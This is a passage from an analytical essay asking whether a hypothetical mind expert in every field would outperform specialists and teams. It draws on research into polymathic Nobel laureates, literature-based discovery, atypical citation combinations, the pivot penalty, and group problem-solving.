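| Correlation | Chance of being in the top 1 in 1,000 in all ten | Expected number of people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10⁻³⁰ | practically zero |
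| 0.25 | 4 × 10⁻¹² | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 600 |
| 0.75 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 87,000 |
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 8.2 million |

Even the 600 fall far short of the uniform expert. The top 1 in 1,000 in any field includes 8.2 million people, and the uniform expert matches the best of them in every field. If the threshold is raised to 1 in 8.2 billion, and the correlation between fields is 0.5, the chance that a given person meets it in all ten fields drops to about 1.5 × 10⁻²¹. The odds against even one such person being alive are about 80 billion to one.

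The model also overestimates how many people are expert in many fields. A correlation of 0.5 may be reasonable for aptitudes, but expertise also takes time, and time spent on one field can't be spent on another. If each field took ten years to master, ten would take a century. Near the top, the correlation between trained skills could even be negative. The 600 is a safer estimate of how many people might have the talent than of how many have the expertise.

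A one-in-10³⁰ mind is not necessarily capable of one-in-10³⁰ feats. Raising the correlation between skills from 0 to 0.5 makes the same person 7 × 10²² times more common without changing what that person can do. Somebody in the top 1 in 1,000 at each of ten unrelated party tricks would also be one in 10³⁰. Rarity matters only if valuable problems go unsolved because nobody has the right combination of skills.

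### Are good problems waiting between the fields?

John Wentworth's essay *Being the (Pareto) Best in the World* (2019) starts from the observation that great opportunities seldom last, because somebody else takes them first. One way around this is to be the best in the world at something. Wentworth points out that a person can be the best at a combination of skills without being the best at any one of them.

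It is hard to become a leading expert in proteomics (the large-scale study of proteins) or in macroeconomic modelling. It is much easier to get good enough at both that nobody else is better at both. Someone who does this is on the Pareto frontier for those two skills, and may be the best qualified person in the world to solve some problems that involve applying macroeconomic models to protein data.

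The value of being the best at a combination of skills depends partly on how close the nearest rivals are. If one rival is slightly better at statistics and slightly worse at gerontology, and another is the reverse, very few problems suit the person between them best. The value also depends on how many useful problems call for the combination. Table tennis plus sprinting probably has few, while cryptography plus monetary economics has many. Wentworth points out that 100 specialties form about 10³⁰ combinations, far more than there are people to fill them.

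The uniform expert would face as little competition as anyone could, and it could pick the best problems at the intersection of any fields. But Wentworth's evidence that those problems are valuable is mostly the reputation of interdisciplinary work. Some combinations of fields are empty because they contain no useful problems. Others fill up once people notice their value. If statistics keeps solving problems in gerontology, for example, gerontologists will learn statistics. Still, few people will leave a comfortable career to start again in an unrelated subject, so a good niche could stay open for decades, and the uniform expert could fill it without retraining.

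Wentworth also says that academics can easily find promising research topics by working with someone from another department. If so, some niches may be empty only because the right two specialists haven't met.

### Do people who span fields achieve more?

The best-known evidence is about Nobel laureates. Root-Bernstein and Root-Bernstein (2022), in *Polymathy Among Nobel Laureates as a Creative Strategy*, searched biographies and autobiographies of all 773 people who won a prize between 1901 and 2008. They looked for lasting interests in seven areas, ranging from crafts and performing arts to science and sport. In both physics and medicine, twice as many laureates had interests in two or more areas as had interests in only one. In economics, 19 times as many did.

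Nobel laureates in science also seem more likely than other scientists to have an artistic or craft hobby. Priceonomics' *The Correlation Between Arts and Crafts and a Nobel Prize* gives figures from an earlier analysis by Robert Root-Bernstein and colleagues. Laureates were 2.85 times as likely as the average scientist to have such a hobby, members of the US National Academy of Sciences 1.7 times, and members of Britain's Royal Society 1.9 times.

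The information about ordinary scientists came from a survey they filled in in 1936, whereas much of the information about the laureates comes from biographies and obituaries, whose writers look for colourful details. In Inside Science's *To Win a Nobel Prize in Science … Make Art?* (2018), Robert Root-Bernstein urges caution about comparing such data, and adds that people who work several jobs to survive may have no time for hobbies. Root-Bernstein and Root-Bernstein also found nothing about the outside interests of about a fifth of the science laureates. If all of those laureates had only one interest, the two-thirds majority in physics and medicine would shrink to about 53%.

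A more awkward problem is that Nobel committees may favour breadth. The Root-Bernsteins report that the committees often reward people for joining separate fields, and that at least a quarter of literature laureates won for work in more than one genre. They take this as evidence that breadth is a good creative strategy, but it also means that a count of broad laureates partly measures the committees' preference for breadth.

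Most of these people weren't top experts in two fields, either. The economist Herbert Simon, who also contributed to computer science, psychology and philosophy, comes much closer to the uniform expert than a physicist who plays the violin. But a modest second skill can still matter. Dorothy Hodgkin, who grew up drawing finds at her parents' archaeological digs, brought a highly trained eye to working out the structures of molecules.

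Comparing winners with near misses avoids some of these difficulties. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 datasets covering 34,839 adult top performers in science, music, sport, chess and other professions. Nobel laureates had studied, worked or practised in more fields than scientists who had won high national honours but no Nobel, and had made slower progress early in their careers. World-class athletes had likewise spent more time on other sports than athletes who reached only national level. They had typically practised two other sports over nine years of childhood and adolescence.

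The gap in breadth was 0.58 standard deviations in science, 0.51 in athletics and 0.39 in music. If the scores follow normal distributions, a randomly chosen laureate would be broader than a randomly chosen runner-up about 66% of the time, compared with 50% if the two groups were equally broad. The science figure isn't fully independent evidence, because one of its two datasets compares laureates with Royal Society and National Academy honorees and probably overlaps with the hobby data. *What Makes a Champion?*, an earlier analysis of 6,096 athletes by some of the same researchers, reached a similar conclusion for sport.

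Critics soon suggested that the results might come from looking only at elite performers. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) pointed out that short players seem to do well in the NBA, but only because they have to be exceptionally skilled to get in. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025) quotes a similar criticism by Michel Nivard, who argues that early and adult performance are positively correlated in the population, and that selecting elite performers mechanically reverses the correlation.

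Whether that happens depends on how people get into the sample. Suppose early and adult performance correlate at 0.5 in the whole population. Among the top 1% by adult performance alone, the correlation falls to about 0.18. Among the top 1% by the sum of the two, it falls to about −0.55. The criticism therefore holds only if early success helps people get into the sample separately from how good they become. That is easy to imagine for Nobel nominees, since early fame attracts nominations, and for athletes, since junior stars get places and coaching. An early narrow start could help people get in the same way, which would make breadth look better than it is.

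The chess result is harder to explain away, because the sample consists of the players with the highest adult ratings. Players who ranked in the world's top three had ratings 62 points lower at age 14 than those who ranked fourth to tenth. But that comparison involved only 24 players, and the chess data don't cover practice in other fields.

Güllich and colleagues offer three explanations for the link between early breadth and later success. People who try several disciplines may find one that suits them better, they may become better learners, and they may run less risk of burnout or injury. Only the second has much bearing on the uniform expert, because the first and third are about how a person gets to the top of a field, and the uniform expert is already there in every field.

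The review also covers some evidence on breadth in adult work, which is more relevant here. Among 911 operas by 59 composers, an opera tended to be more successful if its composer had already written a lot across all genres, and less successful if the composer had written many operas in the same genre. Another study looked at "hot streaks", periods when scientists, artists and film directors produced several high-impact works in close succession, and found that they usually followed a few years of more varied work. Because that study follows the same people over time, differences in talent between people are less likely to explain the result, although people may do varied work partly because they are still searching for a good subject.

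The cleanest comparison of generalists and specialists, in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier* (Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, 2019), uses the effect of the Soviet Union's collapse on mathematics. Soviet mathematicians had been far ahead in some subfields, but their government had kept most of their work from the rest of the world. When that work came out around 1990, some subfields changed quickly and others hardly at all. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when he learned from a Soviet colleague that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such questions.

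Teodoridis and colleagues followed 6,358 non-Soviet mathematicians from 1980 to 2000. They measured each person's breadth before the collapse as

1 − √(*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*₃₃²)

where each *s* is the share of the person's papers in one of 33 subfields. Specialists had published in only one subfield and scored 0. Generalists scored above 0.29, which is what someone gets by dividing papers equally between two subfields. To compare output, the researchers counted each paper as one plus the number of citations it received.

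After the collapse, specialists in the slow-moving subfields produced about 22% less than generalists, relative to where the two groups had stood before. In the fast-moving subfields, specialists produced about 43% more on the same measure, a figure that combines the 22% deficit with their 83% gain relative to the slow subfields. The researchers argue that generalists do better when a field stands still because they can borrow ideas from elsewhere, while specialists run out of new combinations, and that specialists do better when new results arrive quickly because they understand and use them sooner. Competition may add to the effect, because collaborators also moved towards specialists in the fast subfields.

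Mathematicians had no control over when the Soviet Union collapsed, but they had chosen how broadly to work, so generalists and specialists may have differed in other ways. The generalists were already more productive, partly because people who publish more have more chances to publish widely. The researchers therefore matched 2,038 generalists with 2,038 specialists who had similar records, and got similar results. The pattern also held in Japan, where there was no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians to compete for jobs. Matching can't account for unmeasured traits such as curiosity, but curiosity could explain the reversal only if it helped in slow subfields and hurt in fast ones.

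### What would breadth do without the loss of depth?

Teodoridis and colleagues point out that a generalist with the same total experience as a specialist has, by definition, less expertise in each field. The uniform expert has breadth without losing depth. To see what the mathematicians' results imply for it, we can write a generalist's output relative to a specialist's as *R* = *B* × *L*, where *B* is the gain from breadth and *L*, which is at most 1, is the share of output that remains after the loss of depth.

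The study measures only *R*, which was about 1.28 in the slow subfields, assuming the two groups were equal before the collapse. If thinner knowledge reduced the generalists' output by 20%, breadth by itself made them 1.6 times as productive. So where human generalists outperform specialists, their results probably understate how much breadth would help a system that kept its depth.

Generalists' results are much less informative where they fall behind. In the fast subfields, *R* was about 0.7. Breadth may have added nothing there while the loss of depth cut output by 30%, or breadth may have multiplied output by 1.4 while the loss of depth halved it. The data can't distinguish these two possibilities, which have very different implications for the uniform expert.

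The human evidence also covers very little breadth. The broadest mathematician in the sample, with a score of 0.53, was about as spread out as someone who divides papers equally among four or five subfields of pure mathematics, so we can't tell from this whether a fiftieth field would add as much as a second. Güllich and colleagues suggest that about two additional disciplines may be a good number for people. But each extra discipline takes time from the main one, so that number depends on the lost time as well as on how much the extra disciplines help. And because all these studies compare individuals with each other, even a very large *B* wouldn't show that one broad mind can beat a team.

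The uniform expert may also share the human problem of keeping up. By definition, it has top skill in every field at a given moment, but fields advance. One copy thinking around the clock at human speed would have about 88 hours a year for each of a hundred fields, while a specialist working full time has 2,000. Unless it learned much faster than people do, or what it learned in one field helped a lot in the others, it would start to fall behind in the fastest-moving fields, much as the generalist mathematicians did.

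## Do discoveries come from joining distant fields?

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, argued that the scientific literature contains "undiscovered public knowledge". In an essay for the OECD, Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues describe how one article can report that A affects B and another that B affects C, without anyone having read both and wondered whether A affects C. If there is a lot of such knowledge, a mind that has mastered every field could make discoveries just by thinking about what is already in print.

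Swanson's first example concerned Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the blood vessels in the fingers close up. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later search tool, describes the steps. In articles on Raynaud's, Swanson found a few reports that patients had unusually thick blood and less flexible red cells. Swanson then looked for anything that alters those two properties, searching the literature on blood for articles whose titles didn't mention Raynaud's, and found that fish oil in the diet makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. The two groups of articles didn't cite each other, but together they implied that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, which nobody had proposed.

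An inference like this can easily be wrong. Thick blood might be a side effect of the illness rather than a cause, in which case thinning it would do nothing, so the idea needed a clinical trial. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports one by doctors at Albany Medical College, who randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. They timed how long the patients' fingers withstood cold before the blood stopped flowing. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31 minutes to 47 after six weeks. The benefit appeared only in patients with primary Raynaud's, the kind that isn't caused by another disease. Five of 11 such patients on fish oil stopped having attacks in the test, compared with one of nine on olive oil.

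Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge*, presented the trial as support for the whole idea, but the support is fairly weak. The doctors report a p-value of 0.05 for the five-to-one difference, but a two-sided exact test on the same counts gives about 0.16. They also may not have needed Swanson's article, which had appeared only about two years before their first results. The trial's abstract doesn't mention it and gives a physiological reason for trying fish oil. If they had the idea independently, Swanson's search was right but brought the discovery forward by very little.

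Swanson worked in a library school, so the case shows that an outsider can spot a link that two groups of specialists have missed. It is weaker evidence about what top skill in both subjects would add, because the discovery took wide reading more than deep expertise. A rheumatologist and a blood specialist could probably have made it in a short conversation. Outsiders may also benefit from not having absorbed a field's assumptions about which questions are silly. The uniform expert would be an insider in every field, so it might lack that advantage, although it could compare each field's habits of thought with those of the others.

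In the second example, from 1988, Swanson listed eleven indirect connections between migraine and magnesium deficiency. But a few people had already made the direct connection, as Swanson explains in *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries* (2011). In 1973 a German doctor, H. Vosgerau, reported that magnesium injections had quickly stopped migraine attacks in ten patients. Other researchers cited his article twice in the next fifteen years.

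In the ten years after Swanson's paper, Vosgerau's article and two other early reports received about 57 citations, and all but two of the citing articles also cited Swanson. By 2025 there were enough clinical trials and earlier reviews that *Magnesium and Migraine*, itself a review, concentrated on the largest and newest. Swanson guesses that doctors ignored Vosgerau because nobody knew in 1973 how magnesium could affect migraine, and that eleven possible mechanisms made the claim believable. In this case, breadth helped explain and revive a discovery that somebody had already made.

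### What has the method found since?

Swanson's approach grew into a field called literature-based discovery. An early program, Arrowsmith, took two sets of medical articles, then found and ranked the words that appeared in both sets of titles. A person then had to decide which words pointed to a real biological mechanism.

The results have been modest. Smalheiser and colleagues, who all work in the field, count roughly 25 specific hypotheses from its main research groups and a few others, some of them confirmed by experiment. By October 2021 there were 1,928 publications on the subject. Lardos, Aghaebrahimian and colleagues (2022), in *Computational Literature-based Discovery for Natural Products Research*, searched more broadly and found 57 biomedical publications with 91 examples of proposed links. Many of these were rediscoveries that researchers had used to check that their software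 worked.

Moreau (2023), in *Literature-based discovery*, goes further and calls the field "built on sand". For three decades its researchers have mostly tested their programs by checking whether they can rediscover Swanson's findings about fish oil and magnesium. Knowing the answer in advance can influence how people design the program, and two successes can't show that a method works in general. Those two weren't neutral test cases either, since Swanson had both Raynaud's and migraine. The main alternative is to give a program the literature up to some year and see whether it predicts which terms will later appear together. This supplies plenty of cases, but most are meaningless, such as the appearance of "Ebolavirus" and "professional burnout" together in the medical database.

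Programs also have trouble picking out the good links. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* started from Raynaud's and ranked everything indirectly connected to it. Fish oil came 1,025th when the program counted shared connections and 1,512th on a more refined measure. At the $1 million per test assumed in the earlier recombination example, testing down the better list would have cost a billion dollars before reaching fish oil. Nobody tested the higher-ranked candidates, so some of them may have been good too. In *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery*, a later method ranked fish oil between 45th and 141st, depending on the settings, though its designers already knew they were looking for fish oil.

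Some attempts have succeeded. *Emerging areas in literature-based discovery* (Sebastian and Smalheiser, 2023) describes one in which researchers combined a literature search with measurements of chemicals in the body and identified an enzyme as a possible drug target for cardiac arrest. Experiments in living organisms supported the result.

This record is weaker evidence about the uniform expert than it may seem. The programs had enormous breadth but hardly any understanding, and they failed mainly at judging which of thousands of links made biological sense. A mind with a top expert's knowledge of both subjects should be far better at that. *SKiM-GPT* uses a language model to evaluate the hypotheses, in an attempt to supply the missing judgement. Still, the record suggests that breadth of reading isn't worth much without judgement.

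Smalheiser and colleagues point out a problem that good judgement might not solve. The further a hypothesis departs from current knowledge, the more surprising it is and, other things being equal, the less likely it is to be true. For example, if one steroid helps patients with COVID-19, similar steroids probably will too, but this would surprise no one. The uniform expert can't escape this trade-off by knowing more fields, and can only get better at recognising the surprising hypotheses that are true.

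Combining closely related topics may be more fruitful than joining distant fields. In *Gaps within the Biomedical Literature*, Peng, Bonifield and Smalheiser (2017) looked within established fields for topics that one would expect to see studied together but that no article combined. Articles on human disease that filled such a gap received more citations than other articles and were more likely to appear in high-impact journals. Researchers presumably choose the most promising gaps to fill, so a randomly chosen gap would do worse. A specialist in the field could also have found these combinations without expertise in a distant one.

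### Seventeen million reference lists

The fish oil and magnesium examples became famous because they worked, so testing whether unusual combinations succeed in general requires a large sample that includes ordinary papers. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi et al., 2013) studied 17.9 million papers from all fields of science and treated each paper's reference list as a record of the knowledge it combines. A paper that cites articles in two journals counts as combining those journals. The 15,613 journals in the database form about 122 million possible pairs.

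Popular journals will appear together often just because everyone cites them, so the researchers compared the real data with randomly shuffled citations. The shuffling kept the number of citations to and from each paper the same. Each pair of journals then gets a score,

*z* = (observed count − average count after shuffling) / standard deviation after shuffling

A positive score means the pair occurs more often than expected by chance, and a negative score means less often. In 1980, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

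A paper has many pairs, and the study summarised them with two numbers. The median score shows how conventional the paper is overall. The score at the 10th percentile shows whether it has a tail of unusual pairs, which the researchers defined as a score below zero at that point. They called a paper a hit if it was among the top 5% by citations within eight years of publication. For papers from 1990 to 2000, the hit rates were as follows:

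| | No unusual tail | Unusual tail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median score in the lower half | 2.05% | 5.33% |
| Median score in the upper half | 5.82% | 9.11% |

The best papers, by this measure, were very conventional overall but had a few unusual pairings. The pattern held across decades and in most fields, and citations peaked for papers between the 85th and 95th percentiles of conventionality. This seems encouraging for the uniform expert, which could satisfy the specialists in one field while borrowing ideas from another that they would not have thought to use.

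But in the table, the two effects add almost exactly rather than compound. An unusual tail raises the hit rate by 3.28 percentage points for less conventional papers and 3.29 points for more conventional ones. Conventionality raises it by 3.77 points without an unusual tail and 3.78 with one. If the effects had multiplied, papers with both would have had a hit rate of about 15%.

The unusual pairs in the study also may not be distant ones. Only 40% of the pairs that crossed disciplines in the 1990s were rarer than chance, because researchers in many disciplines often cite each other's work. And 41% of all papers had an unusual tail, so having one can't require an extraordinary combination. The study is good evidence for adding a little unfamiliar knowledge to a familiar subject, but it provides little evidence about combining fields as distant as medieval law and protein folding.

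Reference lists may also reflect how scientists present their ideas more than how they found them, so a radical idea presented in familiar terms would score as conventional. Uzzi and colleagues mention that Newton presented the laws of gravitation using traditional geometry, although the newly invented calculus had been important in working them out, and that Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with the breeding of dogs, cattle and birds.

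Citations are also a poor measure of value. Judged by citations, Vosgerau's migraine article would have counted as a failure after eight years, and still after fifteen. A paper relevant to two fields may collect more citations because it has two audiences, or fewer because neither audience feels responsible for it. Team size may also explain part of the higher hit rate of unusual papers. Papers with three or more authors had an unusual tail 49.7% of the time, compared with 36.1% for solo authors, and larger teams got more citations for nearly every mix of conventional and unusual.

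Unpublished failures could matter more than any of this. The 9.11% is a share of published papers, and failed attempts to join two fields seldom produce a paper. Since 5.82 is 64% of 9.11, unusual work yields fewer hits per attempt than conventional work if its attempts are less than 64% as likely to end in a paper. Nobody knows the actual ratio, because scientists mostly don't keep a record of what they tried.

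### Averages and breakthroughs

The claim that breadth makes a system superhuman depends mostly on rare, very large successes. A top-5% paper isn't one, since about 90,000 of every 1.8 million papers qualify. The reason unusual papers do better also matters a great deal.

Suppose that the quality of papers (or the logarithm of their citations) follows a normal distribution. Unusual pairings could raise the hit rate from 5.82% to 9.11% either by making papers slightly better on average or by making results more variable without changing the average. The two explanations fit the published hit rates equally well, but they imply different chances of reaching levels above the hit threshold. The table shows how many times more likely an unusual paper is to reach each level.

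| Level that a conventional paper reaches | Better on average | More variable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.82% of the time | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 time in 10,000 | 2.5 | 8 |
| 1 time in a million | 3 | 27 |

If the first explanation is right, the uniform expert would get a steady but modest benefit from looking outside each field. If the second is right, nearly all of the benefit would come from rare breakthroughs, and an expert who could tolerate many failures would gain far more. This is the thick-tail question from the theory of recombination, and Uzzi and colleagues can't settle it with hit rates. They found a similar pattern when they counted only the top 1% of papers as hits, but even there the two explanations predict advantages of 1.8 and 2.4, close enough that other differences between the papers could hide the distinction.

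### The pivot penalty

Scientists who move into a new field do badly on average, although one might expect them to do well if joining fields is useful, since they bring knowledge that researchers already in the field lack. Hill and colleagues measured how far new papers and patents depart from their authors' earlier work, and found that impact falls as this distance grows, which they call the "pivot penalty". An anonymous reviewer, in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the work's strong data and broad applicability.

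This is consistent with the results on unusual pairings, because one study measures how unusual a paper's combination of sources is and the other measures how far its author has moved from earlier work. A paper can combine unusual sources even if its author has worked that way for years. An oncologist who writes an ordinary paper about chip design has made an enormous pivot, but the paper need not draw on oncology.

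What the penalty implies for the uniform expert depends on its cause. For a move of distance *d*, one can write the average impact, compared with staying put, as

*I*(*d*) = *V*(*d*) × *E*(*d*) × *A*(*d*)

Here *V* is the value of the problems and combinations available at that distance, *E* is the share of that value that remains after accounting for the author's lack of expertise, and *A* is the effect of how other people receive the work. The uniform expert is expert in every field, so its *E* is always 1, but any fall in *V* would still reduce its impact. If a distant move halves average impact, the uniform expert loses nothing if the whole fall comes from *E* and half if it comes from *V*.

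Missing expertise must account for some of it. Expert skill transfers poorly between fields, so a newcomer could hardly match a veteran's work. A newcomer may also choose worse problems, because it takes knowledge of a field to tell which problems are ready to be solved.

But distant combinations could easily be worth less on average too, as the chicken ice cream remark suggests. People also move for reasons unrelated to finding a good combination, such as funding, boredom or a crisis that needs more people. The *V* in the data is the value of the moves people actually make. The uniform expert could skip moves that looked unpromising, so its average might be a good deal higher.

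The best direct evidence is about the reception of newcomers, *A*, though it comes from the start of careers. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) examined applications to doctoral programmes and found that applicants did worse the further their intended subject was from their earlier one. The penalty per unit of distance was 0.035 for applicants without a recommendation from somebody in the new field and 0.009 for those with one, a reduction of 74%. The difference between the two penalties wasn't statistically significant on the study's main measure of distance, but it was on both alternative measures.

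A letter from an insider can't make a combination of fields more valuable, so the result suggests that admissions committees are worried about the applicant. It doesn't show whether they are right to worry. Somebody with a recommender in the new field has often taken courses or done research there, and may be better prepared. So the letter could help because it reduces a prejudice or because it is evidence of expertise that other applicants lack. Either explanation would favor a system with proven top skill in the new field. But admissions committees judge people rather than finished research, and the penalty for published work may have other causes.

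The Unjournal's reviewer suggests that the timing of rewards and changes in journal preferences might each explain part of the pivot penalty, and that the study might have measured distance better by fields than by journals. The reviewer also thinks the study includes too little about the benefits of pivoting. Pivots can carry a penalty on average even if a few matter enormously, just as unusual pairings can bring a benefit on average even if very few lead to breakthroughs.

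None of this evidence separates *E* from *V* well enough to estimate numerically how well the uniform expert would do. It would clearly do better than human newcomers, but it is much less clear whether it would do better by combining distant fields than by staying within single fields, where it also has top skill.

### How many links has everyone missed?

The number of valuable links still to be found is the number of untried combinations multiplied by the share that are valuable. Swanson began to estimate the number of untried combinations in one area of medicine, the effects of substances on diseases. The US National Library of Medicine's subject headings included 9,284 terms for diseases and 32,726 for substances, which gives just over 300 million possible pairs.

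Swanson then took random terms from both lists, dropped those unsuitable for searching, and looked for articles published between 1965 and 1987 on each of 846 pairs. He found none for 789 pairs (93%). Most of these pairs are surely not worth studying, since there is no reason to expect a random substance to affect a random disease.

Nine pairs had a handful of articles that almost nobody had cited, like magnesium and migraine before 1988. Four of these involved magnesium or migraine, which Swanson had added as a known case, and the other five came from the random terms. Five in 846 is about 0.6%. If the same rate held for all the suitable terms, which make up perhaps 86 million pairs, the medical literature of the time would have contained about half a million neglected leads. That estimate could easily be off by a factor of several, since it rests on five cases and many of the substance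 names are synonyms. Poor health kept Swanson from finishing the experiment, so it never showed whether any of the five leads was any good. Half a million leads would have included 500 useful treatments if one in 1,000 worked, but only five if one in 100,000 did.

The uniform expert would be slow to find them all. At one minute per pair, it would need 23 days of continuous thought to consider every listed substance for one disease, and 578 years to do so for all the diseases. If each disease had its own specialist who judged the substances as quickly, the specialists could all finish in about 14 working weeks. They probably couldn't judge as well, because a specialist in one disease doesn't know the pharmacology of 32,726 substances.

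Useful links between existing findings remain to be found, since one person with a library found two in a couple of years. Many are probably as modest as fish oil for cold fingers, and most will need a trial before anyone can use them. Thirty-five years of searching by computer have not turned up many great discoveries that could be made from existing findings, although the searchers had poor judgement and few of their candidates reached a laboratory. A mind with expert judgement in every field would find more. The studies don't show whether it would find only hundreds of small improvements or also a few combinations that change a whole science.

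## Can a team of specialists match one all-round expert?

Two specialists could probably have connected fish oil and Raynaud's by talking. If most useful combinations are like that one, a good team can do nearly everything the uniform expert can, and breadth won't get the expert past the second bar. The expert has a real advantage only where talking is a poor substitute for knowing both subjects.

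Talking takes time, and the number of pairs who might need to talk grows faster than the team. A team of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 5 people have 10, 50 people have 1,225 and 200 people have 19,900. If everyone in a team of 200 spent 15 minutes a week with each of the others, each person would talk for about 50 hours a week, which would leave no time in a normal working week for anything else.

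Real organisations avoid linking every pair of people. If everybody reports to one coordinator, a team of 200 needs only 199 links, but anything the oncologist tells the chip designer then passes through someone who may understand neither subject. It is better to split the project so that most pairs never need to talk. The formula therefore gives the maximum number of links a team could need, and a project approaches it only when every part depends on every other part.

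### Groups against their best members

Psychologists have measured coordination loss by comparing a group's performance with that of the best person among the same number working alone. That person is roughly comparable to the uniform expert, because each is one individual at least as good at the task as anyone in the group.

Groups sometimes outperform the best of an equal number of people working alone. Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues (2006), in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*, gave people a code in which ten letters stood for ten numbers. On each trial, the solvers proposed an equation in letters, saw the answer in letters, guessed at the code and learned whether the guess was right. A well-chosen equation can identify more than one letter. If the numbers are the digits 0 to 9, for example, they add up to 45, so adding all ten letters gives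 the letters for 4 and 5. Groups of three, four and five used more complex equations than the best of the same number of individuals, and needed fewer trials. Pairs did worse than the larger groups, and groups of five did no better than groups of three. Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, also found that groups of three beat the best individuals at similar puzzles.

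Four-person groups did less well in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, where they had to work out a hidden rule from examples. They were as good as the best of four individuals at rejecting implausible rules, but found the correct rule only as often as the second-best. A likely reason is that in arithmetic, a person with a good equation can show the others that it works, whereas a wrong rule can fit the same examples as the correct one. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, draw a similar lesson from older research, in which human groups could match their best member when people knew who the expert was and could demonstrate that an answer was right.

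The difficulty of the task matters too. Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021), in *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, asked people to assign students to dormitory rooms. Each student valued each room differently, and the assignments had to follow rules such as "Students A and J may not share a room or be in adjacent rooms". An easy version had six students, four rooms and two rules, and a hard one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules.

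The researchers first tested 1,200 people individually. They then randomly assigned people to work alone or in groups of three that communicated by text chat. This produced usable results from 234 individuals and 196 groups. For a fair comparison, they drew three similar individuals and picked either one at random or the one who had done best in the first test.

The groups' solutions were better than those of a randomly chosen individual but slightly worse than those of the highest scorer, by about 0.08 standard deviations. On the hardest problems, the groups were as fast as the fastest individual and more efficient (score divided by time taken) than every kind of individual. On the easiest problems, they were less efficient than the best individuals.

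The software recorded every move, so Almaatouq and colleagues could see how groups spent their time. Groups found a first solution sooner at every level of difficulty, and on the hardest problems they also reached their best solution sooner. They then lost time looking for improvements they didn't find and agreeing to submit. These losses stayed about the same as the problems got harder, while the time saved grew. Groups also failed 14% of the time to submit the best solution they had found, compared with 6% for the highest-scoring individuals.

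Efficiency here measures elapsed time, so three people who finish as fast as one count as equally efficient despite using three times the labour. That measure is right for the second bar, which allows the team more people than the single expert. But everyone in the experiment saw the whole problem and nobody brought special knowledge to it, so the groups lost efficiency to coordination without gaining the main benefit of a team of specialists. A ten-minute chat among three people also can't show whether those losses would stay constant with 200 people over several years.

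### Comic books

The closest human test of whether knowledge combines better in one person or in a team is a 2006 study of comic books by Taylor and Greve, with "Superman or the Fantastic Four" in its title. The science writer David Epstein explains in *Lateral thinking* that they could track both rises and falls in the comics' value, so the data included flops as well as hits. They compared creators by the number of genres they had worked in, such as comedy, crime, fantasy and horror. This number mattered more than the publisher's resources, the creator's years of experience or how many comics the creator had already made.

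A team of three people who had each worked in one genre did better than an individual who had worked in two. Beyond four genres the result reversed, and one person who had worked in all of them outperformed a team whose members had worked in the same genres between them. Teams gained only some of the benefit that an individual got from the same range of experience.

This supports the view that breadth compounds better inside one mind, and it suggests that the advantage grows with the number of fields. The growth in links could explain why. Suppose that extra heads make a team 30% more productive than one person, and that each link between two specialists loses 5% of the value. With *k* specialists, the team's output relative to that of a single person who knows everything is

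1.3 × 0.95^(*k*(*k* − 1)/2)

The team leads by 11% with three specialists, but falls 4% behind with four and 22% behind with five. With ten, the single mind is almost eight times as productive. These numbers are invented, and the eightfold lead requires all ten fields to depend on each other, which is true of hardly any real project.

The evidence from comics is limited. Publishers may offer new genres to their most talented creators, so the number of genres a creator has worked in may partly measure talent. The uniform expert would not have that advantage, because it is no more talented in any field than the specialists it is compared with. A comic also benefits from a single voice, and one person can make all of it. Learning to write both horror and crime is much easier than learning both oncology and chip design, so we don't know whether the crossover in science is anywhere near four fields.

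In *The Grammar of Diverse Knowledge Combination in Teams*, Boudreau and Kaushik (2024) warn that causal evidence about diverse knowledge in teams is limited. They separate three explanations for the effects of this diversity: people recombine each other's ideas, they divide specialised labour, and they get along well or badly. A uniform expert can recombine ideas and avoids conflict with colleagues, but it can't divide labour. If diverse teams achieve most of their results by dividing labour, the uniform expert would gain much less from its breadth than they do from theirs.

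### Why scientists work in teams

Scientists have been moving towards teams for decades. In "The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge", Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi compared discoveries by groups and individuals from 1955 onwards and found that teams were increasingly dominant. Fisher (2025), in *From the Page*, cites their study as evidence that the lone genius is "more myth than reality". *Organizing for innovation*, a paper on how to put together an inventive team, cites research by Singh and Fleming in which teams were more likely than lone inventors to produce high-impact inventions. But it also describes contradictory findings about which mixture of people works best, possibly because fields of technology differ.

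The success of teams is only weak evidence that a team would beat the uniform expert. Because of the burden of knowledge, no scientist knows enough alone, so scientists have a reason to work together even if coordination is very wasteful. The uniform expert would know enough to work alone. Testing whether it would lose to a team would require comparing teams with individuals who know everything the team knows, and there are almost no such people outside the comics industry.

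Large teams may also have a weakness. In 2019 Wu, Wang and Evans reported in *Nature* that small teams tend to disrupt science and technology, while large teams tend to develop existing ideas. Evans told the news site Inverse that "large teams are expensive", so they choose safe projects. The uniform expert would cover as many fields as a very large team while working alone, so perhaps it could take on unusual projects that need many fields. But if large teams are cautious because they are expensive, the expert's advantage would come from being cheaper, and a large team with a patient funder could take on such projects too. Funders may also give established ideas to large teams, in which case size isn't the cause.

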